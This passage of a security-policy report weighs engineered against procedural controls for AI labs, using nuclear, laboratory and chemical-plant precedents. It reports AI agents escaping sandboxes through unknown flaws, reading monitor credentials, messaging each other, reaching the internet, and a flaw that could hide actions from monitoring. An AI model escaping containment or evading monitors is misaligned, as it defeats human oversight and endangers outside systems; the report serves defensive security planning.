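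Engineered controls also have gaps, including some that nobody knows about. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types of tamper-evident seal, which are supposed to show whether someone has opened a container. The researchers defeated all 120 in ways the usual inspections didn't detect, taking about five minutes on average and using materials from a hardware store. Some high-tech seals did worse than simpler ones when people used them as they would in the field. OpenAI's package server is a closer example, since the company's agents got out through flaws it hadn't known about.

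One reply is that finding an unknown flaw takes skill, while anyone can use access that has been left open. This argument was stronger when few attackers had that skill. Models can now find new flaws, and a developer may run thousands of copies in the same environment, so they may find in days a flaw that human attackers would have missed for years.

A better reply is to choose engineered controls that leave little to attack, such as having no network connection. The second premise therefore supports simple barriers much more than complicated ones. It also supports using several independent controls rather than one excellent one. OpenAI drew that lesson from the events of July, writing that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust."

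### Checking in advance

An error at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota shows how hard it is to check compliance. On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with nuclear warheads under one wing, and nobody on board knew. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles and was supposed to have removed their warheads first. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the error to a change of plan. Staff had substituted one rack of six missiles for another in the plan, but the daily work documents still listed the original rack, which still had its warheads.

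Four groups should have caught the mistake:

| Group | What it had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Storage crew | Verify the status of every weapon in the building before any other work | Did not do so properly |
| Towing crew | Verify the payload before connecting the trailer | Skipped the check |
| Aircraft crew chief | Verify the payload before accepting it | Skipped the check |
| Flight crew | Check each missile before accepting the load | Skipped the check |

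The checks had been weakening for years. Live and inert missiles look the same from outside, so the staff used to mark inert ones with placards and orange cones. By 2007 they used a single sheet of paper. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, but to save time the crews had started connecting the trailer during the check. Some personnel didn't think "verify" meant physically looking. The Board found that inspections had missed these changes, and that some readiness inspections required a unit to prepare only one aircraft.

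This strongly supports the third premise. The base's procedures required four checks, but all four groups probably believed that the missiles were harmless, so one false belief could make every check fail. Procedures did help at Barksdale, where a crew that followed the rules found the warheads.

Spot checks of compliance can also be rigged. At Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, the security contractor Wackenhut told its guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings mock attackers would target. Until 2003, it received "outstanding" ratings and $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in these exercises, as Bunn and Sagan recount.

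Engineered limits are easier to check, but a check covers only the routes someone thought of, and only the system as it was that day. OpenAI notes that gaps can come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. Each engineer may have a good reason for a change and not know that it affects security.

OpenAI's remedy is to have its own AI agents keep attacking its systems to confirm that the most important limits still hold. A company can easily automate hourly tests of a firewall, but an approver tested every hour on whether they read requests carefully would soon notice the tests. Continuous testing largely solves the problem of drifting settings, though the agents can still miss a route around the limits. The third premise is the strongest of the three.

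### People with legitimate access

The conclusion wouldn't follow automatically even if all three premises were true, because a barrier does little to stop people it is designed to let through. Bunn and Sagan report that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

Requiring two insiders to act together does not always prevent theft. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and forced both to help. The two-person control worked as designed, and neither manager needed to be dishonest.

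Engineers can reply that barriers should also limit what trusted people can do. A hardware cap on outbound bandwidth slows a blackmailed custodian as much as a hacker. But the cap doesn't cover physical copies, so vetting, supervision and searches still matter most where staff handle them.

People also get around barriers that obstruct their work. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, calls this the "Dedicated Worker problem", because the most committed employees are often the ones who prop open a locked door to get a job done. Propping the door open saves time immediately, while the break-in it could allow may never happen. Bunn and Sagan describe a case in which staff at a Russian nuclear facility left a security door open on the day American auditors came to photograph it.

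This is a good objection to badly designed barriers, but procedures have the same problem. Bunn and Sagan cite an estimate that at least 30 percent of the security rules in any large organization are pointless, ineffective or harmful, and they warn that people who learn to ignore senseless rules may start ignoring useful ones too. If researchers need software packages every day, an offline server well stocked with them will do more for security than a ban with a slow process for exceptions.

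### When more security backfires

After the September 11 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan, later the coauthor of the insider guide, warned that adding guards could make a site less secure. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, gave three reasons:

- **Common-mode errors.** A second or third engine can keep an aircraft flying if one stops, but each engine is also one more that could catch fire and destroy the plane. In the same way, each new guard could turn out to be working for the attackers.
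- **Social shirking.** People do less when they expect others to do the job. Norman's example is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because of switches installed upside down, after more than 100 people had reviewed it.
- **Overcompensation.** People who feel safer take more risks.

The mathematics of shirking depends heavily on how much each new guard distracts the others. If each of *n* guards stops an attack with probability *e*, and one success is enough, the force succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. In Sagan's example, a lone guard succeeds 75 percent of the time, and each extra guard lowers everyone's individual chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replaced the subtraction with a proportional loss of 15 or 5 percent. The resulting chances of success are:

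| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15 percent | Each loses 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The sixth guard makes the whole force useless under Sagan's assumption, whereas six guards are almost certain to succeed under Bunn's milder one. Bunn said there was no public data on which was realistic, and recommended collecting some from mock attacks. He also noted that a larger force can follow a two-person rule, and that one traitor among 20 guards matters less than one among five.

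Ghaffarzadegan's simulation in *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. In an earlier version of the paper, Ghaffarzadegan explains that infiltrators made security fall as the guard force grew and that shirking made the effect worse, while overcompensation alone did not cause a fall. The model kept the capacity to supervise guards constant as their number rose, so an organization that also hired supervisors might avoid the problem.

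Sagan's argument is therefore a reason to check whether extra security will backfire, but it doesn't prove that it usually does. The argument applies most directly to procedural controls. A third approver may read a request less carefully because two colleagues have already signed it, whereas a second firewall filters traffic the same way whether or not there is a first. But common-mode errors do affect machines. For example, a new monitoring tool with access to every server gives an attacker one more way to reach them all. A company could also overcompensate by running more dangerous tests because its sandbox is stronger.

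### How AI differs from warheads and viruses

The biggest difference between warheads and weights is that weights can be copied, and a late check can't recover a stolen copy. When the crew at Barksdale found the warheads, the Air Force still had all of them, so a late check was enough to end the danger.

Viruses also multiply, which makes a laboratory leak more like a theft of weights, but doctors can often intervene after an exposure. Balbontin and colleagues report that of the 781 people exposed in Canadian laboratories from 2016 to 2022, 96 percent did not develop an infection and 92 percent received a consultation, treatment or other follow-up. A response to weight theft, however, is too late once the copying has finished, which strengthens the case for engineering controls on weights. This matters less for evaluation environments, where stopping a run early can still prevent most of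 the harm.

AI companies can also remove human steps that biology laboratories can't. Someone has to handle a sample to study it, and many laboratory incidents happen during handling. Most AI staff can use a model without direct access to its weights. The record of laboratory accidents may therefore understate how much engineering controls could achieve in AI.

However, an AI company's barriers can fail faster than a laboratory's. Roots take a long time to break into a pipe, but an engineer can mistakenly open a network in seconds, and automated tools can repeat the mistake on thousands of machines. A model under test may also look for gaps in its barriers, which a pathogen doesn't do. An AI company therefore needs to check its barriers far more often than a laboratory does.

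### The case for putting organization first

Eugene Habiger, a former commander of US strategic forces who later oversaw security at the Department of Energy, said that "good security is 20 percent equipment and 80 percent culture." The percentages are a rule of thumb, but there is a serious argument that culture matters more, because organizations decide which barriers to buy, who maintains them, and whether a manager with a deadline may switch them off. If those decisions are bad, even good equipment provides little protection.

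In 2012, for example, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke into Y-12, passing through four layers of fences and setting off several detectors. According to Bunn and Sagan, nobody checked the alarms until the protesters had been hammering on a building that held enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that could have shown guards what had triggered an alarm had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was construction work.

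The detectors worked, so the equipment was not solely to blame. Neither were the guards, since better cameras would probably have helped and managers had tolerated the broken ones. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake on June 27, when they let a run continue after a correct alarm.

Minot allows a comparison within one service. The Defense Science Board found that units responsible for land-based nuclear missiles, which had only the nuclear mission, had stayed tightly focused on it. They still recorded each warhead's serial number and signed for it at every handover. The bomber units had moved into a command that mainly flew fighters and had dropped that practice. The official reason was that bomber weapons normally stayed on base, so the difference in focus may not be the only cause. The Board also found that official reports had warned of declining attention to nuclear work for at least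 a decade, with little lasting response. A later review by the Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management described a serious erosion of expertise and discipline.

Outside pressure can also affect these decisions. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven US programs that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. Companies had more gaps in the security measures they adopted where leadership, requirements, verification or enforcement was weak.

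The culture-first view is right about causes, but it is less useful as a guide to spending. A company can't install a good culture or easily tell whether it has one, and inspections are a crude substitute. Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board* that three and a half years after Minot, the Board recommended fewer inspections of nuclear bomber and missile units. Culture can also fade when leaders or priorities change, whereas a well-built barrier keeps working for a while after people lose interest. It may therefore be best to use periods of strong attention to build limits that a less careful successor would find hard to remove.

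### The case for removing the hazard

Engineering controls may also be the wrong place to start because removing the hazard is more reliable. Nobody can steal a copy of the weights that doesn't exist, and a model can't escape from a test that is never run. Removing the hazard protects against insiders, unknown flaws and poor maintenance, even if nobody knows which of them is the real threat.

Older fields often recommend this. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reviewed high-containment laboratories in 2009 and proposed a strategic plan to keep their number and capabilities "no greater than necessary." Klotz argues that some questions about dangerous bird flu can be answered without live strains that spread through the air between mammals. After Minot, the Defense Science Board recommended that the Air Force stop storing nuclear weapons in the same buildings as missiles without warheads.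 The warheads would still exist, but a crew collecting unarmed missiles could no longer take armed ones by mistake.

OpenAI used the same approach after the attack. It blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it. It also moved saved versions of the model family to restricted storage and deleted the copies in their original locations.

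By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work using the model family, but on July 29 OpenAI found and shut down another version still in light use. A company can only remove the copies it knows about, so it needs an accurate inventory first. Keeping new copies out of unapproved locations, as Anthropic's storage controls do, makes that inventory much easier to maintain.

Deleting every model after an incident would also destroy the best evidence about what went wrong. Anthropic could replay the Irregular incidents only because it still had the models involved, and those replays showed which instructions and exit commands might have prevented the incidents. A company could keep one well-protected copy for investigators and delete the rest.

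Canceling a test removes less of the hazard than deleting a surplus copy of the weights. A surplus copy adds risk and provides no information, so the company should delete it before investing in better security for it. Canceling a test protects outsiders from an escape during that test, but the model keeps whatever dangerous abilities it has. If the company then releases the model, it must choose safeguards without knowing which dangerous abilities they need to address. Canceling makes most sense when the company also holds back the model, or when a safer test can answer the same question.

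## Estimating how much each control contributes

A company that has deleted its surplus copies of the weights and canceled its least useful tests still has to choose controls for what remains. It can estimate their value in five steps:

1. List the routes to harm, such as an intruder copying weights over the network or an employee carrying them out on a drive.
2. Place each control on the routes that it blocks.
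3. Estimate how often each control would fail when needed.
4. Look for anything that could defeat several controls at once.
5. Compare the time it takes to detect and stop the harm with the time the harm takes.

A control's contribution is how much the risk would rise without it. That depends on how reliable it is and on what other controls block the same route. Suppose a company expects one serious network intrusion a year and one dishonest weight custodian every ten years. The intruder has to get past three controls, while the custodian only has to get past two-person approval. Each control fails 1 time in 10, independently of the others.

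| Route | Attempts a year | Chance that every control fails | Thefts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying over the network | 1 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Carrying out a drive | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The total is 0.011 thefts a year, or about one every 90 years. A fourth network control that also fails 1 time in 10 would lower the total by 8 percent. Searching custodians as they leave, with the same failure rate, would lower it by 82 percent. The search is a procedural control, but it is the better choice here because the drive route has so few other controls.

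### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical companies use a standard version of this calculation called layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. An analyst picks an event that could start an accident, such as too much liquid flowing into a tank, and estimates how often it happens. The analyst then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each protective layer fails. According to *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, one "credit" for a layer means a 0.1 probability of failure, so each credit cuts the expected frequency of the accident to a tenth.

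Many safeguards get no credit for reducing risk. *LOPA and Human Factors* requires each credited layer to be independent of the starting event and of the other layers, able to stop the accident, kept in working order, and proven to be as reliable as the analyst assumes.

It is easy to misjudge whether controls are independent. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes a plant that draws liquid from several storage spheres. The starting event is an operator failing to switch away from a sphere that is running low. The low-level alarm on that sphere gets no credit as an independent protection layer (IPL), because the operator was already relying on the same level reading.

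AI companies can make the same mistake. On July 19, agents inside OpenAI's research systems read credentials for a monitoring tool's sensors. If a monitor's credentials are stored in the system it watches, one intrusion can defeat both, so the monitor is not an independent layer.

#### How much credit a person gets

The standard references are two books from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, published in 2001 and 2015. Both accept a human response to an alarm as a protection layer if it meets their criteria. Bridges and colleagues consider a failure chance of 0.1 justified without further calculation only if all of these are true:

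- The person has at least 15 minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it and act.
- Written instructions say when to respond and how.
- The response doesn't involve several people.
- The person can see whether the action worked.

If any of them is false, the company has to calculate the probability of failure or measure it in drills. Drafts of the 2015 book contained much of this advice on validation, but the published version omitted it. An operator whose error started the problem gets no credit for correcting it, since the fatigue or misunderstanding that caused the error may still be present.

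Some companies give human responses no credit for reducing risk, partly because error rates are hard to measure. Bridges and colleagues think this goes too far, because instruments fail too and a person can recognize a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. But *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* notes that nuisance alarms and alarm floods affect how operators respond, so an estimate of their reliability from quiet conditions may be too optimistic when alarms are frequent.

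By these rules, OpenAI could not have assumed a failure chance of 0.1 for its response to the June 27 alarm. OpenAI had plenty of time, since the breach of Hugging Face was still two weeks away. But the response probably involved several people, and OpenAI has not said whether they had clear criteria for stopping a run. Its new rule does set a criterion, which is to pause unless the alarm can be shown to be false. The rule still depends on both security and research staff, so OpenAI would need drills to justify even 0.1.

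### Time to detect and time to harm

In plant engineering, the process safety time is the time between a dangerous deviation and the accident. Bridges and colleagues usually want the whole response to take no more than half that time. They also want operators to have more than 10 minutes to respond out in the plant, or more than 5 minutes if they can do everything from the control room.

The same comparison shows how a bandwidth cap affects the value of an alarm. The table assumes a thief is copying a 1-terabyte model compressed to a sixteenth of its size.

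| Outbound connection | Time to copy | Half of that | Can people be expected to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped, 10 gigabits a second | 50 seconds | 25 seconds | No |
| Capped at 1 megabyte a second | 17 hours | 9 hours | Yes, if someone is on call overnight |
| Capped at 10 kilobytes a second | 10 weeks | 5 weeks | Yes, even after a slow investigation |

An alarm that a person has to answer contributes almost nothing on the uncapped connection, but with the cap in place, the same alarm and staff could stop most of the theft. Scoring each control separately would miss how much the alarm's contribution depends on the cap.

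Splitting the response into stages also shows where an improvement would help. In the UK institute's July incident, staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the unauthorized activity had begun three days earlier. Ending the runs faster would have changed little, but an alarm designed for that evaluation might have eliminated most of the three-day delay.

The same limit applies to physical alarms. The SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues takes its response times from US government rules for rooms that hold secret material. Guards have 15 minutes to respond if the material is in approved containers and 5 minutes if it is in the open. Five minutes is less than the 15 that Bridges and colleagues want before assuming a failure chance of 0.1. A company that relies on a 5-minute response should calculate the chance that it fails or measure that chance in drills.

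### Failures that share a cause

Three layers that each fail 1 time in 10 would all fail together 1 time in 1,000 if their failures were independent. If a tenth of each layer's failures instead come from a shared cause that defeats all three, such as a stolen administrator account, that cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each layer also fails separately with probability 0.09, so the probability of three separate failures together is 0.09³, or about 0.0007. The total probability that all three layers fail is about 0.0107, or 1 in 93.

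Almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so adding layers hardly helps:

| Arrangement | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Three layers, no shared causes | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three layers, 10% of failures shared | 1 in 93 |
| Four layers, 10% shared | 1 in 99 |
| Three layers, 1% shared | 1 in 508 |

Nobody has published the real share for an AI company. A security team can still look for likely causes by checking which accounts, suppliers and software the layers share, and which assumptions they all depend on. Irregular's open connection affected four developers because they shared a supplier. Within Anthropic's tests, the staff also wrongly believed that the connection was closed, and the prompt contained the same error.

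Using different technologies is one remedy, and the SL5 Standard does this by pairing encryption devices from different suppliers. But according to the NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, diversity adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes and unauthorized settings. Two devices from different companies can also fail for the same reason if the same tired engineer configures both. Chemical and power plants have similar trouble with alarms, and Kosmowski (2013), in *Problems in designing and operating of functional safety solutions*, calls the design of an independent alarm system a current issue.

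### When one checker misses what the other missed

Two people who each miss a problem 1 time in 100 would both miss it 1 time in 10,000 if they worked independently. But they may read the same misleading document, or the second may trust the first. The handbook for the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann wrote for nuclear power plants in 1983, adjusts for this with five levels of dependence. In the table, *p* is the second checker's ordinary chance of missing the problem, here 0.01.

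| Dependence | Second checker's chance of missing it if the first did | Chance that both miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* = 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*)/20 ≈ 6% | 1 in 1,680 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*)/7 ≈ 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + *p*)/2 ≈ 51% | 1 in 198 |
| Complete | 100% | 1 in 100 |

At moderate dependence, the second checker is certain to repeat the mistake in one case out of seven and errs at the ordinary rate in the rest. Under complete dependence, the second check adds nothing. The four failed checks at Minot were probably close to completely dependent, since every crew seems to have believed the missiles were harmless.

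*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the handbook gave no documented basis for the fractions and recommended revising them as data became available. But analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park estimated dependence from the errors of student operators who ran a simplified nuclear plant simulator. In the eight pairs of actions they list, a failure in one action raised the chance of failure in the next by more than the moderate formula assumes. Where the formula uses one in seven, or 14 percent, their estimates ranged from 20 to 100 percent. This spread suggests that no single level of dependence fits every pair. The results are weak evidence that the handbook is too optimistic, because each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and all eight pairs included at least one trial in which both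 actions failed.

Dependence was lower when the two actions used different parts of the control screen or were different types of task. If that also holds for security checks, the second checker should use a different method from the first. For example, one person could read the firewall's rules while the other tries to connect to an outside address. Yang and Park call their analysis preliminary, but using different methods also makes sense because a connection test can reveal an error that both people would miss when reading the rules.

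### Rare faults over many runs

Developers run so many tests that even a very unlikely fault may occur. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs. If a fault has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in each run, the chance of it occurring at least once in that many runs is 1 − 0.99999¹⁴¹⁰⁰⁶, or about 76 percent. Even if all of those runs had been clean, the true rate could have been as high as 1 in 47,000, at 95 percent confidence.

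Anthropic's search found break-ins in six runs, or 1 in 23,500. That average is of little use for estimating the risk of any particular run, because all six involved an open connection that most runs presumably didn't have. For planning, a company needs to know how often a connection is open by mistake and how often a model uses an open one to do harm. An isolation check reduces the first rate, and better instructions or training reduce the second.

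### Attackers choose their route

These formulas treat control failures as random, but an attacker looks for the weakest route and deliberately uses it. In the invented example at the start of this section, suppose the network intruders learn how good the network controls are and bribe custodians instead. The drive route would then get 1.1 attempts a year, and expected thefts would rise to 0.11 a year, ten times the original estimate, even though no control has become weaker.

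Cathedral's researchers did something similar when they turned from Anthropic's own software to its suppliers' programs.

Repeated attempts are a problem too. If each of 700 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is about 50 percent. If the agents can leave each other messages, as OpenAI's could, the other 699 no longer need any luck. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes their advice to design controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities." (SI is the agencies' abbreviation for super intelligence.)

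Against an intelligent opponent, a company should therefore judge its security by the attacker's best route instead of an average over all routes. In the example, a well-informed attacker succeeds 1 time in 10, however good the network controls are. RAND's 2024 ratings are closer to this approach because they estimate how likely each class of attacker is to succeed with each method. However, most of RAND's experts commented on only a minority of the methods, so some ratings may reflect few opinions.

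The chance formulas are still useful for accidents, which caused many of the gaps in 2026. Nobody at Irregular or Anthropic left the connection open on purpose. Analysts can use failure rates to estimate how often such gaps appear and how long they last, then assume that a capable attacker or model will find any that stay open.

### What tests can add to the estimate

Drills can measure how reliably people respond to alarms, so the failure rate doesn't have to be a guess. A team that succeeds in 29 realistic drills in a row can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 10, because a team that failed 1 time in 10 would have only about a 5 percent chance of such a streak (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). Showing a rate below 1 in 100 with the same confidence takes 299 successes in a row, or nearly 25 years of monthly drills, which is a good reason not to claim such a low rate for people answering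 alarms.

Repeating a test on an unchanged firewall mostly produces the same result, so a thousand passes provide little evidence about unknown flaws. Frequent tests are valuable because they limit how long a known kind of mistake can last. If someone opens a connection by mistake once a year and it takes six months to notice, as it did at Irregular, the connection is open about half the time. If software tests the connection every hour and closes it at once, it is open for at most about 1 hour in 8,760. This is a large improvement from a cheap control, but it applies only to the connections that the test covers.

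An SC Media advisory on AI security assessments recommends retesting whenever a model, tool or data source changes, because a six-month-old result may describe a different system. It also warns against testing the model when the question is about the system. If a model refuses a forbidden request, the test doesn't show whether the software would have allowed the action. A better test simulates a model that complies and checks that the software still blocks the action.

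A red team, which attacks a system with its owner's permission, can find attack routes that nobody listed. The October practices recommend using both people and AI systems to attack the controls and the monitors before relying on them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that AI systems should do this only where actions outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems.

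The agencies also suggest canaries, decoys placed where an agent should never be. Canaries are useful in a hacking test because touching one is a violation even if the rest of the agent's hacking looks normal. Before restarting agents after an incident, operators should confirm that monitors, logs, allow-lists and shutdown mechanisms all work. OpenAI's July 7 restart shows why these checks are worthwhile, although a working shutdown mechanism would not have fixed the connected package server.

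Near misses provide more data than incidents. According to National Law Review, the agencies count as a near miss any event that stopped short of an incident but made one imminent or reasonably foreseeable. The misconfigurations that Anthropic's models exploited without breaching outside systems would probably count. A company that records only breaches might have one or two cases a year, too few to estimate how much each control contributes. A record of near misses could show which layer usually stops a problem and which layers it gets through first.

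A red team's failed attack shows only that this team did not get in with the budget it had. If the team was weak, its failure is little evidence that a strong attacker would also fail. No commercial red team can use bribery, threats or burglary, as an intelligence agency might.

### How the mix changes with the attacker

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on August 25, 2026, turns one of RAND's five security levels into a detailed standard with 262 controls adapted from NIST's catalog. The SL5 Standard uses the same catalog to defend against a much stronger attacker.

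| | RAND's SL3 standard | SL5 Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Organized cybercriminals and insiders | A leading state's top-priority operations, comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion |
| Number of controls | 262 | 43 |
| Coverage | 31 highly feasible attack vectors | Measures that take years to prepare |
| Intended timetable | 6 to 12 months | Ready by 2028 or 2029 |

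The tougher standard has fewer controls because it is a partial draft. Thiergart and colleagues list only what a company needs to start early, such as special buildings and chips. They expect the company to also adopt most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

In 2024, RAND told AI companies to prioritize a set of measures that were all feasible within a year. They give an idea of what a company can do about criminals and insiders in that time. RAND has also recommended encrypting weights and restricting access by role. The table sorts a sample of these measures and the SL5 measures.

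| | Mainly engineering | A mixture | Mainly procedural |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's near-term measures | Confidential computing; hardened interfaces; encrypted weights | Keeping weights on a few monitored systems; access by role | Insider-threat program; outside red teams |
| SL5 Standard | Bandwidth cap; signed code; encryptors from two suppliers; shielded racks | Two-person approval; screening of incoming data | Background checks; two-person presence; human review of suspicious data; insider-threat program |

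Both rows contain every kind of control, but they differ most in how much the company can rely on noticing an attack. A criminal group often has to move quickly and may make mistakes, so monitoring and a prompt response can stop much of what it does. A leading state may stay hidden for years, so human responses to alarms deserve much less credit, and limits that work without detection, such as the bandwidth cap, matter more.

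Strong attackers also use routes that weaker ones rarely do. A state can pick up information from a computer's electromagnetic emissions, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that an advanced model might vary those emissions to send messages. Their standard requires shielded racks that weaken the signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power ten-billionfold. A company worried only about criminals would get more from spending that money on preventing password theft.

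RAND's design for highly secure inference data centers, which run trained models, takes the engineering approach furthest. It divides the system into strictly separate parts, uses data diodes (hardware that lets data flow only one way), and relies on mathematical proofs for critical components. RAND says companies could build such centers today with proven technology. But they would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so they would suit national security or emergency response better than an ordinary chatbot.

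Staff procedures also become more important against states, which can recruit or plant insiders. *AI Security Priorities* describes fraudulent applicants who use stolen identities and AI-generated images to get IT jobs, and sometimes operate "laptop farms" to reach company systems. It says most technology companies' background checks are insufficient, and warns that a single compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. An alarm would come too late to stop such a theft, so the company has to screen people before they get access and limit what each person can copy.

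#### Why counting controls doesn't work

Five of the SL5 Standard's 43 controls deal with hostile content in incoming data, such as text that could corrupt a model in training. They cover isolating the data, detecting attacks, having people review suspicious items, and analyzing the findings. The standard states that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The bandwidth cap, which should limit theft even if every detector fails, appears under just one control. Counting controls would therefore give the five weak controls five times the weight of the stronger bandwidth cap.

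The way a catalog divides safeguards into numbered controls is partly arbitrary, and splitting one control into three would raise the count without improving security. FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, reproduces NIST's catalog in its *rev5 control guidance*. One entry there enforces conditions on how people may use an account, and the next covers monitoring unusual use and reporting it. Each counts as one control, although the first can block a login at 3 a.m. and the second is useful only if someone reads the report in time.

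A target that outsiders could check would name an attacker, the attacker's budget and an acceptable chance that the attack succeeds. Companies rarely specify all three. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's aim of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights, which covers criminals, corporate spies, employees and broad, untargeted state programs. It criticizes Anthropic for giving only a vague estimate of the resources to devote to security and no threshold for how well the controls must work. It would still be hard to prove that a company met a threshold such as "a skilled team with $1 million and three months succeeds less than 1 time in 10", but a failed test could show that it had not.

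## What security costs, and what the rules require

A company may know which control would reduce its risk most and still choose another because it is quicker or cheaper to adopt. Competitors' practices and legal requirements also affect the choice.

### Why companies choose procedures

A manager can write or withdraw a rule within days. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that the company's 30-minute rule for pausing runs was in place by August 18, about four weeks after it discovered its role in the Hugging Face breach. The specialized buildings and chips in the SL5 Standard take years to prepare, and a company can't undo the construction of a shielded building if the threat turns out to be smaller than it feared.

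Software controls fall between these extremes. After the July incident, OpenAI "fairly quickly" restored a restricted way for models to run code, but it then had to examine each workload before restarting it. A significant number of workloads were still waiting in mid-August.

Procedures take little work to introduce, and most of the work comes later, when staff have to carry them out. Suppose researchers make 100 requests a day to bring outside software into a test environment, and a reviewer spends 10 minutes on each. Over 250 working days, the reviews would take about 4,200 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. Suppose also that an offline package store would take 3,000 hours to build and 500 hours a year to maintain. If it replaced all the reviews, then after about ten months it would have saved as many hours as it took to build and maintain. If each request also held up a researcher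 for an hour, the reviews would use up to 25,000 more hours a year, and the store would reach that point much sooner.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a company might reasonably prefer the reviews. If it expects to replace the test environment within six months, it may never recover the cost of the store. AI companies rebuild their systems often, which is a reason to choose procedures even when an engineering control would be cheaper over several years.

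Engineering controls can also be expensive to run. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, although the figure varies widely between workloads.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have given up

Anthropic's largest known effort began in early April 2026, before the summer's incidents, when it temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers spent an average of three months on this, that is about 38 person-years.

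The effort still missed the weakness that mattered in July. Anthropic acknowledges that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. The connection at Irregular was open throughout the effort, and closing it would probably have taken a tiny fraction of those 38 years.

A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that an OpenAI executive also reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August to improve its security infrastructure, according to The Indian Express. This claim rests on one unnamed source, and without a headcount it is hard to compare with Anthropic's figure. OpenAI has confirmed more generally that it redirected staff to security, safety and alignment.

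Both companies also stopped some of their work. Much of the stopped work was reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

| Work | Length of pause | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking tests of unreleased models | Brief for internal tests; not stated for external ones | Both running again by August 31 |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Most training running again by August 31; some environments waiting for review or a better classifier |
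| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Over by August 18 |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | At least several weeks | Still on hold on August 26 |
| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days in September | Running again since October 1 |

It is unclear whether OpenAI's October restart included the large run it had put on hold in August.

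The September pause followed another containment failure. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that on September 2 a research model used a misconfiguration to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it restarted training 11 days after the pause began, so the pause must have begun around September 20, more than two weeks after the model got online. OpenAI said it contained the incident, so it probably paused training to repair the system rather than to stop the model.

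OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents attack its research environment. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and barred internet access during frontier training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes this as "building an offline world".

Finding several ways out before a model used them in earnest seems worth eleven days. But the flaws also show that OpenAI's work in August had not been enough. METR and Redwood Research found other flaws in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after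 security overhaul* (2026).

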